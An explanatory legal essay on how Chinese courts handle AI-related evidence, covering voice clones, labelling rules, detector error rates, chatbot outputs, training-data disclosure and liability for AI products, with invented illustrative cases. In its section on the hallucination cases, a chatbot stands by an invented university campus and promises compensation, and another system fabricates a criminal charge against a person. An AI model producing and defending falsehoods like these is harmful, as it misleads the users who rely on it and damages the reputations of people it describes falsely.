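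A blockchain record is much more useful when the platform captures the evidence at its source. The Hangzhou Internet Court accepted such a record in June 2018, in the first Chinese ruling of its kind. A media company was suing over an article that another company had republished without permission. An independent evidence platform had automatically captured the web page and its source code, then put their hash on two blockchains. The court examined the platform's independence and its method of capture as well as the hash. The capture linked the file to the defendant's website, while the blockchain showed only that nobody had changed the file afterwards.

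Chinese courts treat some official certificates with similar caution. *科技法治典型案例集*, a case collection published by a Beijing Party office for the rule of law, includes a dispute over 1,505 hours of recorded Mandarin speech. The company that compiled the recordings had registered them as data intellectual property. The Beijing Internet Court accepted the registration certificate as initial evidence that the company held the data and had collected it lawfully. The commentary explains that the other side needed room to disprove this while the law on data rights was still immature. Courts would do well to treat blockchain certificates as initial evidence that the other side can disprove when a file's origin is disputed.

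### A recording that may be synthetic

American writers distinguish "acknowledged" AI evidence, which a party openly presents as AI-made or AI-enhanced, from "unacknowledged" evidence, which a party presents as real. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026), an American law journal article, argues that court rules need to change to deal with both. Suspected clones are the hardest to deal with because the party who files one either denies that AI was involved or does not know whether it was.

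For such a recording, authenticity is the main issue. Relevance is usually obvious, since an apparent admission of a debt matters to a lawsuit about that debt. A party who knowingly files a clone also faces a legality problem. Under Article 4 of the Opinions, training AI on people's voices without consent and producing speech that listeners can identify as theirs is an infringement. Even an openly labelled "reconstruction" of a phone call in the defendant's voice could therefore infringe the defendant's rights, so having an actor read the transcript would be safer.

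A court can learn little about whether a voice recording is genuine by listening to it. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose voice a text-to-speech product had imitated. The court compared the two voices by listening and ruled in her favour because the imitation was good enough for the public to recognise her. A defendant who denies having left a voice message can therefore argue that, because software can imitate a particular person, a resemblance does not prove that the person spoke.

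The opposite danger is that people will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, which American authors call the "liar's dividend" because it benefits liars. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* proposes new jury instructions to prevent this. Chinese courts have no American-style jury, but judges can ask a defendant why a recording might be fake. Answering only that "it could be AI" helps the court little, because that is true of almost every recording. A defendant can give the court something to investigate by showing, for example, that the account was in use from an unfamiliar device that evening.

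Sometimes a court does not need to decide whether AI made or altered the evidence. China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reported an example from Si Yanli of the SPC, in which a woman seeks an injunction because someone has used AI to put her face into a sexual video. If the person spreading the video insists that it is real, she should not need an expert to prove that it is fake, because spreading a real intimate video without her consent would also violate her rights.

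### Why a missing label settles little

Since 1 September 2025, AI services open to the public in China have had to label what they generate. The *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which the Cyberspace Administration and three other bodies issued in March 2025, require two kinds of label. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as a line of text on a video or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. An implicit label sits in the file's metadata, the technical information stored with the content, and identifies the service that made the file. Platforms that distribute content have to check for these labels and mark content as suspected AI output if they find no label but do find other traces of AI.

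Labels would solve much of the courts' problem if every fake carried one. But there are many ways for a file to lack a label:

- Someone made it before September 2025, or with a foreign service.
- Someone made it with open-source software on their own computer.
- The service supplied it without an explicit label at the user's request, which the measures allow if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it.
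- Someone cut out the spoken notice or deleted the metadata, which the measures prohibit but cannot prevent.
- An app discarded the metadata when it compressed the file.
- Someone played the clip aloud and recorded it on another device.

The people most likely to deceive a court are also the most likely to remove a file's AI label, so a missing label should hardly change a judge's view of a suspicious file.

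The presence of a label is stronger evidence than its absence, because few people have a reason to mark their own genuine evidence as AI-made, but it is not conclusive. The measures also forbid forging labels, but a defendant could still add one to a copy of a genuine recording to discredit it. The label may also refer to a harmless change, such as AI-generated subtitles. The judge should find out what the label refers to and, if it names a service, quickly ask that service for its records. A service that supplies content without an explicit label has to keep the related logs for at least six months, so the record of a clone made on 1 March may be gone by early September, before many lawsuits reach a hearing.

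### How often detectors are wrong

A deepfake detector is a program trained on real and synthetic material to tell the two apart. Its accuracy depends heavily on the material it examines. In the ASVspoof 5 challenge of 2024, an international competition for detecting synthetic speech, the best system had an equal error rate of about 2.6%, which means that at one setting it missed about 2.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged the same share of genuine recordings. When entrants could train only on the data the organisers supplied, the best rate was about 8.6%.

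Detectors do worse on material from the internet, where people have compressed, edited and reposted the files. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) collected fakes that were circulating in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio. Open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower on these than on earlier benchmarks, on a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake. Commercial detectors did better, and the best was right about 89% of the time on audio and 78% on video. Those figures are now about two years old, and both detectors and voice generators have improved since, so an appraiser ought to say whether anyone has tested the detector on current generators.

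A detector is much more useful for testing recordings that a party has given reasons to doubt than for screening every recording filed, because the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how many of the recordings are fake. Suppose parties file 1,000 voice messages, of which 20 are clones, and a court runs all of them through a detector that misclassifies 10% of clones and 10% of genuine messages. It catches 18 of the clones but also flags 98 of the 980 genuine messages, so 84% of its alarms are false. If the court tests only messages that a party has disputed with good reasons, and half of those are clones, 90% of the alarms are correct.

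Judges cannot reliably detect fake speech by ear. Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, played English and Mandarin clips to 529 people, who recognised the fakes only 73% of the time. Fakes were about equally hard to detect in the two languages.

Courts therefore need a specialist to interpret a detector's result. In a judicial appraisal, unlike with a website's score, a qualified expert signs a written opinion and can be questioned in court. The expert may well use AI too. Li Bing and colleagues (2026) report in *生成式人工智能等新一代人工智能在司法鉴定领域的应用发展初探* that AI use in forensic appraisal has gradually become more mature and widespread. A party facing such an opinion should ask which program the expert used, how often it errs on recordings of similar length and quality, and what the expert concluded without it.

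### A disputed voice message

An invented case shows how these rules fit together. Ma, a furniture maker, sues Deng, who owns a restaurant, for 18,000 yuan. She says he ordered twenty tables at 900 yuan each and then refused to take them. They signed no contract, and her main evidence is a 12-second voice message from 3 March 2026, in which a man tells her to go ahead with the twenty tables at the price they discussed. Deng says that he never sent it and that the voice is a clone. He has posted dozens of videos to promote his restaurant, which someone could have used to copy his voice.

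**The original device.** Ma files an MP3, and the judge asks for the phone on which she received the message. She has traded it in, after playing the message aloud and recording it on her laptop. Deng produces his own phone, and the message isn't in the chat, but he could have deleted it. If Ma had kept her phone, the judge could have seen the message in the chat, sent from Deng's account. Deng would then have had to explain how someone else came to use his account, which is much harder to argue.

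**Metadata and storage.** The MP3 dates from 10 May, when Ma made her laptop recording. The date fits her story but does not show when anyone spoke the words. She stored the file on a blockchain on 12 May. The hash matches, so the court can accept that nobody has changed the file since then. Deng's objection concerns what happened before 12 May, and Ma has to answer it with other evidence.

The recording contains no spoken AI notice, and its metadata does not mention AI. Ma's laptop created a new file, so an implicit label in the original message would not have survived. The judge therefore cannot infer from the missing labels whether AI made or altered the recording.

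**Appraisal.** Ma has to prove that there was a contract, so she must apply for an appraisal within the court's time limit and pay for it in advance. A fee of 5,000 yuan would be more than a quarter of her claim. The expert compares the message with samples of Deng's speech and reports that the voices match and that there are no signs of splicing. The expert cannot tell whether the voice is synthetic, because the laptop recording has lost too much detail. The match helps Ma less than she might hope, since a good clone would also match.

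**Other evidence.** The text messages in the chat moved to Ma's new phone and are also on Deng's. On 4 March Deng asked Ma whether "all twenty" would fit along the window. On 6 March he transferred 3,000 yuan to her with the note "tables". He says the money was for repairs to his old tables, but he has no invoice and cannot name anyone who saw the repairs.

The judge can now find it highly likely that Deng ordered the tables and award Ma the remaining 15,000 yuan, even though the expert never established that the voice was real. The texts and the payment are strong evidence of the order on their own. They also make the recording more believable, because a forger would have needed luck or planning to match them.

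Without the texts and the payment, Ma would probably lose. Under Article 90 of the 2019 provisions, a court may not base a finding solely on electronic data that is open to doubt, or solely on a copy that nobody can check against the original. Her MP3 is both. Ma has the burden of proof, so she loses if the judge remains unsure whether Deng placed the order. Deng does not have to prove that she faked the MP3. The judgment would not be a finding that she forged anything, and a court would need proof of forgery to punish her for it.

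This result is hard on Ma if she is honest, but the alternative is harder to accept. Anyone with a few minutes of a person's speech could fake an order and leave the victim to prove they never gave it. In a small dispute like this one, keeping the old phone would have helped more than any expert.

Appraisal can still be decisive when the expert has better material. In a sales dispute from the Beijing case collection, a Beijing trading company and a Spanish group gave contradictory accounts of an electronic contract, and an appraisal of the contract's authenticity resolved the conflict. An electronic contract can include signatures, version histories and server records, while Ma's expert had only 12 seconds of re-recorded sound.

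### A genuine recording enhanced by AI

Both sides may agree that an event took place but disagree about what an enhanced recording of it shows. *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*, guidance from the American National Center for State Courts (NCSC), warns that AI has made it easier than ever to enhance, alter or fake evidence. Some enhancement only makes existing information easier to perceive, for instance by raising the volume. Generative tools also fill gaps with content that is likely given their training data.

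In Chinese, adding the single syllable 不 changes 我同意 ("I agree") to 我不同意 ("I do not agree"). If traffic noise covers the middle of the phrase, a tool that cleans up speech might remove a faint 不 or add one that nobody said. Similarly, a tool that sharpens security footage may turn a blurred character on a number plate into a clear 8, even though the original image is too unclear to support that reading.

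The requirement to supply the original is the main safeguard, because an enhanced version does not match the original and so cannot replace it. The party should file both, and the court should assess the authenticity of the original first. The enhanced version is more trustworthy if a second specialist can repeat the process with the same settings and get the same result, though a program can repeat the same mistake every time. Relevance depends on the detail in dispute. If the parties disagree about the time of a meeting and the clock on the wall is legible in both versions, AI changes to the rest of the image hardly matter. Enhancement rarely raises a new question of legality, since cleaning up an unlawful secret recording does not make it lawful.

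In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), an American murder case, the defence offered a phone video that an expert had enhanced with AI software. The judge excluded the enhanced version, partly because forensic video specialists did not generally accept the method. The original remained available. A Chinese civil judge would more likely admit both versions and give the enhanced one little weight, which is reasonable when the judge has compared them and can explain the difference in the judgment.

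Courts shouldn't treat every trace of AI as enhancement. Phones routinely use machine learning to reduce noise and sharpen photographs, often without the owner knowing. If the disclosure duty covered this processing, nearly every photograph would need a declaration, and judges would soon stop reading the declarations. It makes more sense to require disclosure only when someone chose to alter the file afterwards, or when automatic processing could have affected the detail in dispute.

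### An AI system's answer or analysis as proof

When a party files a chatbot's answer, the court first needs to know what the party wants the answer to prove. A saved chat can be good evidence that the chatbot produced certain words, but it is much weaker evidence that those words are true.

In the hallucination case that the provider won, the Hangzhou Internet Court considered whether a promise generated by an AI app was binding. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked the app about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the app's replies maintained that the description was correct and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot make a declaration of intent, and that the promise was not the provider's either. The chat log showed what the app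 had generated but did not establish a binding promise.

Plaintiffs often need to prove what an AI system produced. Under Article 7 of the Opinions, a person who notifies a provider that its AI is generating harmful content must include initial evidence of the infringement. In copyright cases, according to China Youth Daily, the owner must produce initial evidence that the defendant's system generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. The developer may then have to produce its training records. A screenshot is weak evidence of the output because anyone can edit the text of a web page before taking one. A continuous screen recording that starts with logging in and shows the whole conversation is more convincing.

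It is risky to rely on repeating a prompt later to prove how an image was made. In a Stable Diffusion case published in its 2025 collection, the Beijing Internet Court ran the program during the hearing and found that changing a single prompt or setting produced a different picture. The plaintiff could show how he had made the image, and won. In another copyright case, the same court would not rely on a reconstruction that the plaintiff made after the dispute arose, because he had not kept a record of the original process. A party who expects a dispute should save the prompts, settings, model version and output at the time.

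An AI analysis is harder to handle when a party offers it as proof of something else. Suppose a buyer runs 3,000 messages from a supplier through a model, and the output lists fourteen in which the supplier admitted late delivery. This report fits badly into the categories of evidence. It is not testimony, because a program cannot be a witness, and it is not an appraisal opinion, because no qualified expert has signed it or can answer for it in court. The buyer can best use it to find the fourteen messages and file those. The supplier can then check whether any were taken out of context, and the judge decides what they mean. If two turn out to be complaints about another company, the buyer still has twelve, and nobody needs to decide whether the model is reliable in general.

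An AI answer with no supporting material to check deserves far less weight. If the buyer asks a chatbot whether bad steel caused a machine to fail, and the chatbot puts the chance at 80%, the figure looks like a measurement but may not be based on any evidence in the case. The buyer needs an appraisal of the machine to prove the cause. The buyer could also bring a specialist to argue the technical point, but the court would treat the specialist's opinion as the buyer's own statement, and an unsigned chatbot answer should not count for more than that.

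The legality of AI analysis can also matter, because a party who pastes another person's medical records into a public chatbot may infringe that person's rights even if the chatbot's analysis is correct. Whether the court excludes the analysis depends on how serious the infringement is, and the records themselves may still be admissible.

### Criminal cases

China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, as the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes, so courts apply the general rules on criminal evidence. These differ from the civil rules mainly in who must prove what and how the court treats doubt. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Under joint rules from 2016, investigators should seize and seal the original storage device where they can and take steps, such as calculating a hash, to reveal any later change.

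Under the SPC's 2021 interpretation of the Criminal Procedure Law, a court cannot base a conviction on electronic data if it cannot tell whether the data is genuine. This is stricter than the civil rule, which lets a judge use a doubtful recording together with other evidence. If Ma's MP3 were evidence in a fraud trial, the texts and the payment could help show that it was genuine. If the court still could not tell, it would have to exclude the recording and decide the case on the other evidence.

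The rules on AI analysis by the police, such as a program's finding that two images show the same face, are much less settled. According to *论刑事诉讼中人工智能证据的合法性审查规则*, a study of the legality of AI evidence in criminal procedure, such material mostly reaches trial either as an existing kind of evidence or as a class of its own. Reviews of it tend to focus on relevance and objectivity and neglect legality, for which rules are lacking. The study proposes that courts examine the source of the evidence, the process that produced it and the result, and that exclusion be mandatory for some defects and discretionary for others. Examining the source would help most, because the Criminal Procedure Law's article on illegally obtained evidence names confessions, testimony, physical evidence and documents, but not electronic data. A defendant who says that the police fed unlawfully collected photographs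 into a face-matching program therefore has no clear rule to rely on.

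## Proving how an AI system behaved

A saved chat can prove what a chatbot wrote, but a claimant who wants damages must usually also prove that the company behind it was at fault. Most of the evidence for that is on the company's servers: the training data, the settings in use that day, the filters, the logs and the record of earlier complaints. Article 3 of the 2026 Opinions nevertheless keeps fault-based liability as the default to protect a young industry, People's Daily reported in September 2026.

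The Opinions do most to correct this in copyright cases, where Article 12 requires developers to produce some of what they hold.

### The two stages of a copyright claim

In the first stage, the copyright owner produces initial evidence that the defendant's system generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work. If the developer denies infringement, it must produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model operates. Li Jian of the SPC's Third Civil Division said the developer must also supply a scientific basis for its account where necessary. According to China Youth Daily, he explained that AI is complex and opaque and that nobody else can obtain this evidence.

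第一财经 describes the second stage a little more forcefully, saying the court "should order" the developer to provide these things, including records of the training process. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the outlet that this was the most groundbreaking of the new intellectual property rules because it amounts to compulsory disclosure and lets courts see into the "black box". That is fair, but the duty begins only after the owner has completed the first stage and the developer has denied infringement. An artist who only suspects that a company trained on her work therefore cannot use Article 12 to obtain its records.

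The rule matters because a copyright owner normally has to show access, meaning that the defendant saw the earlier work or had a reasonable chance to. An owner can hardly ever prove that a particular drawing was among the millions or billions of images in a training set, but the developer can check the data.

An owner may sue either a developer or a provider, but Article 12's duty to produce training evidence applies to developers. A small company that runs an app on someone else's model may have no training records, so the owner may have to sue the developer too or ask the court to collect the records from it.

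It is also unclear how far the burden of proof moves. The Opinions cannot change a burden set by statute. Article 59 of the Copyright Law gives them some support, since it requires a defendant who denies liability to provide evidence of a licence or a statutory exception. But a developer who denies copying the work is relying on neither. The safest reading is that Article 12 requires the developer to produce evidence, but the copyright owner still loses if the judge cannot decide after hearing both sides whether copying took place.

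### An illustrator's claim

Suppose an illustrator called Luo published a picture book in 2021 about a fox who delivers letters in a patched yellow raincoat. In April 2026 a friend sends her pictures from an image generator that look very much like her fox.

Luo first proves that the fox is hers. Her name is on the book, so a court will presume that she is the author unless someone proves otherwise. She also has the layered drawing files. She then makes a continuous screen recording in which she logs in to the generator and enters "fox postman, picture-book style" fifty times. Six of the results show the same three patches, the same crooked satchel and the same pose beside a green letterbox. The other 44 show only foxes with letters, and they don't infringe her copyright because it protects the way she drew her fox, not the idea of a fox postman.

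She should file all fifty results, because the proportion of near-copies helps the court judge how often ordinary users receive one. If she filed only the six near-copies, the developer could accuse her of hiding the rest. She should also keep her book's title out of the prompt and upload no pages from it. Otherwise the developer could argue that she had caused the resemblance herself.

The developer replies that foxes in raincoats are common in children's books and that it copied nothing. It must produce its evidence. A search that compares the images themselves can find cropped or resized copies. A list of file names would be almost useless, since whoever collected Luo's page from a shopping site could have saved it as "img_0417". If the image search covers the whole training set and finds nothing, the developer has a serious defence, because two artists can draw similar foxes independently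 and, in principle, so can a model. Luo could answer that six close matches in fifty attempts are too many for coincidence. She could also ask whether the search included pictures the developer added in later rounds of training.

If the search finds her book, she has proved access, but her claim still depends on the six pictures because the SPC left open whether training on the book was unlawful. The court would then decide how much responsibility the developer bears by considering the factors in Article 12, which include the type of service, the source of the data, each party's part in generating the content, the precautions taken and the profit made. A developer that had a working filter against near-copies would be in a much better position than one that advertised "picture-book classics" as a style.

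The developer might also produce nothing. Li Jian did not mention a special penalty for this, so the court would turn to existing binding rules. Under the SPC's 2019 provisions on civil evidence, if a party controls evidence and refuses without good reason to submit it, the court may accept the other side's claim that its content is unfavourable to that party. The SPC's 2020 provisions on evidence in intellectual property cases include a similar rule for parties who disobey an order to produce evidence. The judge could therefore draw an adverse inference that the training set contained Luo's book and, given the matching patches, satchel and pose, would probably find that the developer's system had copied her fox.

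Even with the inference, she would still have to show that the two foxes are similar and prove what she lost. As evidence of her loss, she could show what publishers pay to license her drawings. If the developer also withheld its accounts, the Copyright Law would let the court set damages by reference to her figures and evidence.

The judge should ask why the records are missing. Deleting them after receiving the complaint is very different from deleting them years earlier under an ordinary storage policy. But developers now know from Article 12 which records a court will want, so a company that trains a model after September 2026 and keeps none of them will find it harder to claim it had an innocent reason.

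Luo could also sue a shop that used the generator to print her fox on T-shirts. Under Article 12, a user infringes if they knew or should have known of the earlier work, generated something substantially similar, and have no defence such as fair use. Luo wouldn't need training records for that claim. The shop's prompt would be the best evidence, especially if it named her book.

### How much explanation is enough

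The Beijing Internet Court faced this question in a contract case before the SPC wrote Article 12. A user surnamed Tang posted just over 200 characters of advice about part-time work and learning to drive. The platform's software classified the post as unlabelled AI-generated content, and the platform hid it and banned Tang from posting for a day. Tang said no AI was involved.

According to the court's 2025 case collection, a user in this position would normally offer drafts or source files as initial evidence that they wrote the text. The court accepted that someone who types a short post straight into an app has no drafts to offer. The platform controlled the detection tool and judged the result, so it had to prove its conclusion or give a reasonable explanation.

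The platform filed the registration information for its algorithm, but the court could not confirm that this was related to Tang's post. The platform also said that its human reviewers looked for very obvious human emotion, a test that the court found neither scientific nor persuasive. The platform lost and later withdrew its appeal.

The court asked only for a "moderate" explanation, which is sensible. A judge needs evidence about the disputed output, and rarely needs an explanation of every calculation in a large model, which nobody can give. If Luo's developer filed only a general description of its model and its registration with the regulator, it would repeat the mistake of Tang's platform.

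### What different claims require

The copyright rule is an exception. Most AI claims fall under the ordinary fault rule or a rule in a particular statute, and whether the claimant needs the company's internal records can depend on which claim they bring.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | What the other side must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault (Article 3) | The act or output, harm, a causal link and fault | Any facts it relies on in defence |
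| Misuse of personal data | Unlawful handling of the data, and resulting harm | That it was not at fault |
| Failure to act on a notice (Article 7) | Infringing output, a proper notice, no timely response, and harm | That it acted in time, if it says so |
| Urgent injunction (Article 8) | An infringement under way or about to happen, and harm that would be hard to repair | Reasons to refuse or narrow the order |
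| Copyright (Article 12) | That the system generated the content, and substantial similarity | Developer: training data, training process and operation |
| Defective AI product | A defect, harm and a causal link, but not fault | Any statutory defence, such as that the defect did not exist at the time of sale |

Under the ordinary fault rule, claimants can often prove a good deal without access to the AI system. In the voice actor's case, the Beijing Internet Court used contracts to trace her recordings from a media company to a software company, which had built its speech product from a single recording. Nobody needed to examine the model, because the documents showed who had authorised what. Those two companies had to pay damages. Three others that had sold, bought or used the finished product were not at fault and paid nothing, although the company that ran the platform had to apologise.

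In another case from the same collection, users of a bookkeeping app had created "AI companions" with the name and photographs of a celebrity surnamed He. The company argued, in effect, that its users had done this. The court held the company liable as a provider of content because of how the app was designed. The company's algorithm sorted the companions by relationship, such as girlfriend or brother, and recommended them to other users, and the app let users "train" a companion with pictures and lines of dialogue. A claimant could document most of those features by using the app for a few hours.

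Article 3 is harder to satisfy when fault depends on something the claimant cannot see, such as the developer's precautions. Someone whom a chatbot calls a thief cannot tell from the answer whether the company had a filter that failed once or no filter at all. Li justifies Article 12 on the ground that nobody else can obtain the evidence. That is equally true here, but Article 3 has no second stage in which the company must produce its records. The difference is partly defensible because many reputation claims depend on the output and the company's response, and the training data hardly matters. But where precautions are in dispute, judges should use their general powers to reach the same result as in copyright cases.

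A notice under Article 7 avoids much of this difficulty. It must include initial evidence of the infringement and the sender's real identity. The sender should submit it through the provider's complaint channel, keep the receipt, and ask the chatbot the same question again a few days later. If it still calls her a thief, the dispute is now about what the provider did after a known date. Article 7 requires a timely response but sets no deadline in hours or days, so the judge has to consider how serious the content was and how hard it was to block.

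Injunctions are for urgent cases. The SPC's adjudication committee was concerned that victims of face-swapping have trouble proving their case, finding somewhere to complain and paying for a lawsuit, according to People's Court Daily. In Si Yanli's example of the fake sexual video, the court can order the person spreading the video to stop and order online platforms and AI services to take measures. The victim needs evidence of the infringement and of harm that would be hard to undo. She doesn't have to prove that the platform was careless, because the order stops the harm and leaves damages for later. The judge still has to examine the evidence with some care, since the same procedure could be used to suppress a genuine but embarrassing news clip.

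In personal data claims, the presumption of fault helps the claimant only after they have shown that the company handled the data. Article 6 of the Opinions narrows these claims for AI training. A developer may generally make reasonable use of information that people have lawfully made public, unless they have clearly refused or the use has a major effect on their rights. Anyone who refused should keep a dated copy of the refusal.

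### Defective products and assisted-driving crashes

A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. In Legal Daily, Sun Haoliang applies this rule to self-driving cars and other physical AI products, and contrasts them with generative AI, which mostly produces information and does not directly injure anyone. To decide whether an AI product is defective, courts consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it.

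Claimants do not have to prove fault, but they must prove the defect, which can be just as technical. A crash does not prove that the software was defective, since even a good system cannot avoid every collision. The manufacturer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation, but a car may receive new driving software many times after the sale. If an update caused the defect, it would make little sense to free the manufacturer from liability because the car was sound when it left the factory. The Civil Code at least requires manufacturers to deal with defects that they discover after sale.

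Suppose a car with driver assistance switched on fails to brake while the driver is looking at a phone, and it hits a cyclist, causing 300,000 yuan in losses. Under the Opinions, the cyclist can claim against the driver and the manufacturer or seller together if a defect and the driver's fault combined to cause the harm, according to Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026). The rule relies on Article 1172 of the Civil Code, which divides liability by each side's share of responsibility. If the court puts 60% on the defect, the manufacturer owes 180,000 yuan and the driver owes 120,000. If the court cannot determine the shares, each owes 150,000.

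Suing both at once keeps the cyclist from losing two separate cases because each defendant blames the absent one. The claim against the driver is also much easier to prove. The Road Traffic Safety Law generally makes the motorist's side pay when a cyclist was not at fault. In its February 2026 guiding cases, the SPC also confirmed, in the context of criminal liability, that drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after they switch on assistance (Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026)).

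To decide the claim against the manufacturer, the court needs data from the car showing whether the system was on, what its sensors detected, when it warned the driver and when anyone braked. The manufacturer may hold the only readable copy and has an interest in how people interpret it, so a specialist who works for neither side should extract the data.

The buyer of the car may have a simpler claim. As CCTV News reported, the Opinions support a consumer's claim for false or misleading advertising if the manufacturer or seller advertised the system as more automated or capable than it was. The buyer would need the advertisement and evidence of what the car can do, which the owner's manual may provide.

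### How a court finds the technical facts

Chinese courts have several ways to obtain evidence that one side holds and to interpret evidence that a judge cannot understand alone. Under Article 17, courts are to use people with technical knowledge, but the judge chooses the method.

The cheapest way to prove how an AI system behaved is often to seek a court order for the opponent to produce documents or electronic data. The party asking for the order must identify the evidence, explain what it would prove and why it matters, and give grounds for believing that the opponent has it. A request for "all data about the model" is likely to fail. A woman suing over a chatbot's false answer would do better to ask for the version running on 3 March, the filter settings for that day, and any earlier complaints that mentioned her name. If the company refuses without good reason, the court can draw an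 adverse inference.

That inference works well for a fact that the missing evidence would have settled. It works less well for a complicated question, such as why a car failed to brake, because the claimant may not know enough to say what the missing log contained. Judges should also be careful when the company has a believable reason for having no log. Treating every missing log as an admission would make companies liable for not keeping records they had no duty to keep.

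An appraisal is better for a defined technical question that decides the case. An expert could search the training set for Luo's pages or test whether a car's software recognises a bicycle at night. An appraisal of whether two foxes look alike would be wasteful, because the judge can look at them and whether the similarity is "substantial" is a legal question.

Parties can bring their own expert to court to explain a technical point or challenge an appraisal. This helps a claimant most when the company's engineers have given an answer that sounds complete but leaves something out. The court treats what the expert says as the party's own statement, so it is more useful for criticizing other evidence than as proof by itself.

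Technical investigators assist the judge. Courts have used them mainly in intellectual property cases, such as those over patents and software, under SPC rules from 2019. They can suggest what to investigate, attend inspections, question the parties with the judge's permission, and explain the technology when the judges deliberate, but they have no vote. In Luo's case, an investigator could warn the judge before the court issued its order that a search by file name would miss a renamed picture.

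The investigator writes an opinion for the judges, which the parties do not see. This is acceptable when the opinion helps the judges understand the evidence. It is much less acceptable when the opinion answers the question that decides the case, because the losing party cannot point out mistakes. For such a question, the court should order an appraisal, which both parties can challenge, or at least put the investigator's main points to the parties at the hearing. Unlike the investigator, people's assessors with a technical background sit on the bench and vote.

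### Running the model in court

The court can also test the system itself. The best-known Chinese example is *Li v. Liu*, a case in the Beijing Internet Court's collection. On 24 February 2023 Li used Stable Diffusion to make a photo-style portrait of a young woman at dusk. Li chose the model, wrote prompts for what the picture should and should not contain, adjusted the settings, and posted the result on the social platform Xiaohongshu two days later. On 2 March Liu used the picture to illustrate an online article, with Li's watermark cut off.

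In the court's live test, changing the prompts or settings produced different pictures, which supported Li's argument that Li's choices had shaped the image. Liu would have had a good defence if Li had merely pressed a button and accepted the program's output. The court held that the picture was a work of art, that Li was its author, and that Liu had infringed Li's copyright.

Getting a different picture after every change in the test does not by itself prove creativity, since changing a random number also changes the picture. The court relied on the whole process, from Li's first idea to the final selection. In a later case, the Guangzhou Internet Court held that an AI illustration was not a work because there was too little proof of how its maker had created it, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (June 2026).

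Stable Diffusion is also unusually easy to test, because anyone can keep a copy of a particular version. The program starts each picture from random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed, so the same version with the same seed, prompt and settings will produce the same or nearly the same picture. Many commercial services run only on the company's servers and do not let users set the seed. A court testing one of those services can test only what the company offers at the time, which may differ from the version that produced the disputed output.

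For such a test to be useful evidence, the parties should agree on the prompts and the number of attempts beforehand, and a neutral person should enter the prompts. The court should record every result. The company should state which version is running and whether it differs from the one in use at the time of the dispute.

### The two hallucination cases

Neither of the two well-known Chinese cases on hallucination depended on explaining why a model invented something. In the first, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected Liang's claim over the invented university campus. The court ruled that the app's promise of compensation did not bind the provider, and it also had to decide whether the provider was liable for the false information.

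The court treated the app as a service, not a product, and so applied the fault rule. Liang could easily prove the error. But the provider could show that it had used the app's welcome page, user agreement and chat screen to warn users about the limits of AI, and that the app looked up documents before answering to make its output more reliable. The court found that this was reasonable care. Liang said that the false answer had led to a missed chance to apply, but did not prove an actual loss or that the answer had influenced the decision.

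In the second case, an AI system invented a criminal charge, and the court held the provider liable. People's Court Daily contrasts the two outcomes but does not explain what evidence of fault persuaded the second court. The outcomes may be consistent. A wrong answer about a campus may mislead the person who asked, who then has to prove the resulting loss. A false criminal charge damages the reputation of someone else, who may never have used the app or seen its warnings. That person can prove the harm by showing what the system wrote and that other people could read it.

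A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" should therefore count much more against a user like Liang than against a stranger whom the system has defamed. It is also reasonable to expect providers to take more care with some subjects than with others. An invented lecture hall is a nuisance, but someone can lose their job if a system links their name to a crime, and a provider can foresee that harm and add a check for it.

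After the 2026 Opinions, a person in the second claimant's position would be wise to notify the provider at once. If the false charge is still there a week later, the notice and a new recording may be stronger proof than long arguments about the model's design.

### Secret, updated and unrepeatable systems

The evidence rules do not let a party withhold evidence simply because it is a trade secret. A developer may therefore have to hand over training records that can show a competitor which data it bought and how it cleaned them. In intellectual property cases, the court must have people sign a confidentiality agreement or undertaking before they see trade-secret evidence, or order them not to disclose it or use it outside the case. The court can also limit who may see the evidence, and it will not examine it in public.

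Luo only needs to know whether the training set contains her book. An expert could run the search on the developer's own computers, with her lawyer and the developer's engineers watching, and report only the matches and the method, so the developer would not have to hand over its data. This is harder when the claimant is a rival company and the dispute is about the training method. The court could then let only outside lawyers and experts see the material, but their client would have to trust them on points it could not check.

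Updates can destroy evidence even when everyone behaves properly. Under Article 7, a provider should stop infringing output soon after a notice. Providers usually do this by changing a filter or the model, so the system that caused the harm may no longer exist by the time of the hearing. A refusal from the current version does not show how the earlier one behaved. A court also should not treat the change as an admission of fault, because that would punish providers for responding to notices.

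Claimants should therefore record the output before they send the notice. Providers should save the relevant logs, settings and version before they change anything, because those records may show that they had taken proper care. If evidence is in real danger of disappearing, a claimant can ask the court to preserve it, and in urgent cases can do so before suing. The court could order the provider to keep a copy of the model and record its hash, so that nobody can later substitute another version unnoticed.

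The same problem arises in arbitration, which companies often use for disputes over data licences, rented computing power and custom models. The law firm Han Kun (2026) notes in *AI 纠纷解决（一）* that electronic evidence in these disputes is easily lost. It considers the revised Arbitration Law, in force since 1 March 2026, a major improvement because courts must now deal promptly with requests to preserve evidence.

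Some outputs cannot be reproduced even with the right version, because many systems choose their words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot gives a defamatory answer to one in every 200 people who ask the same question. If the court asks the question 50 times, there is a 78% chance that the defamatory answer will not appear. The court would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a company asks the question ten times in front of the judge and gets ten harmless answers, that is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot never gave the defamatory one.

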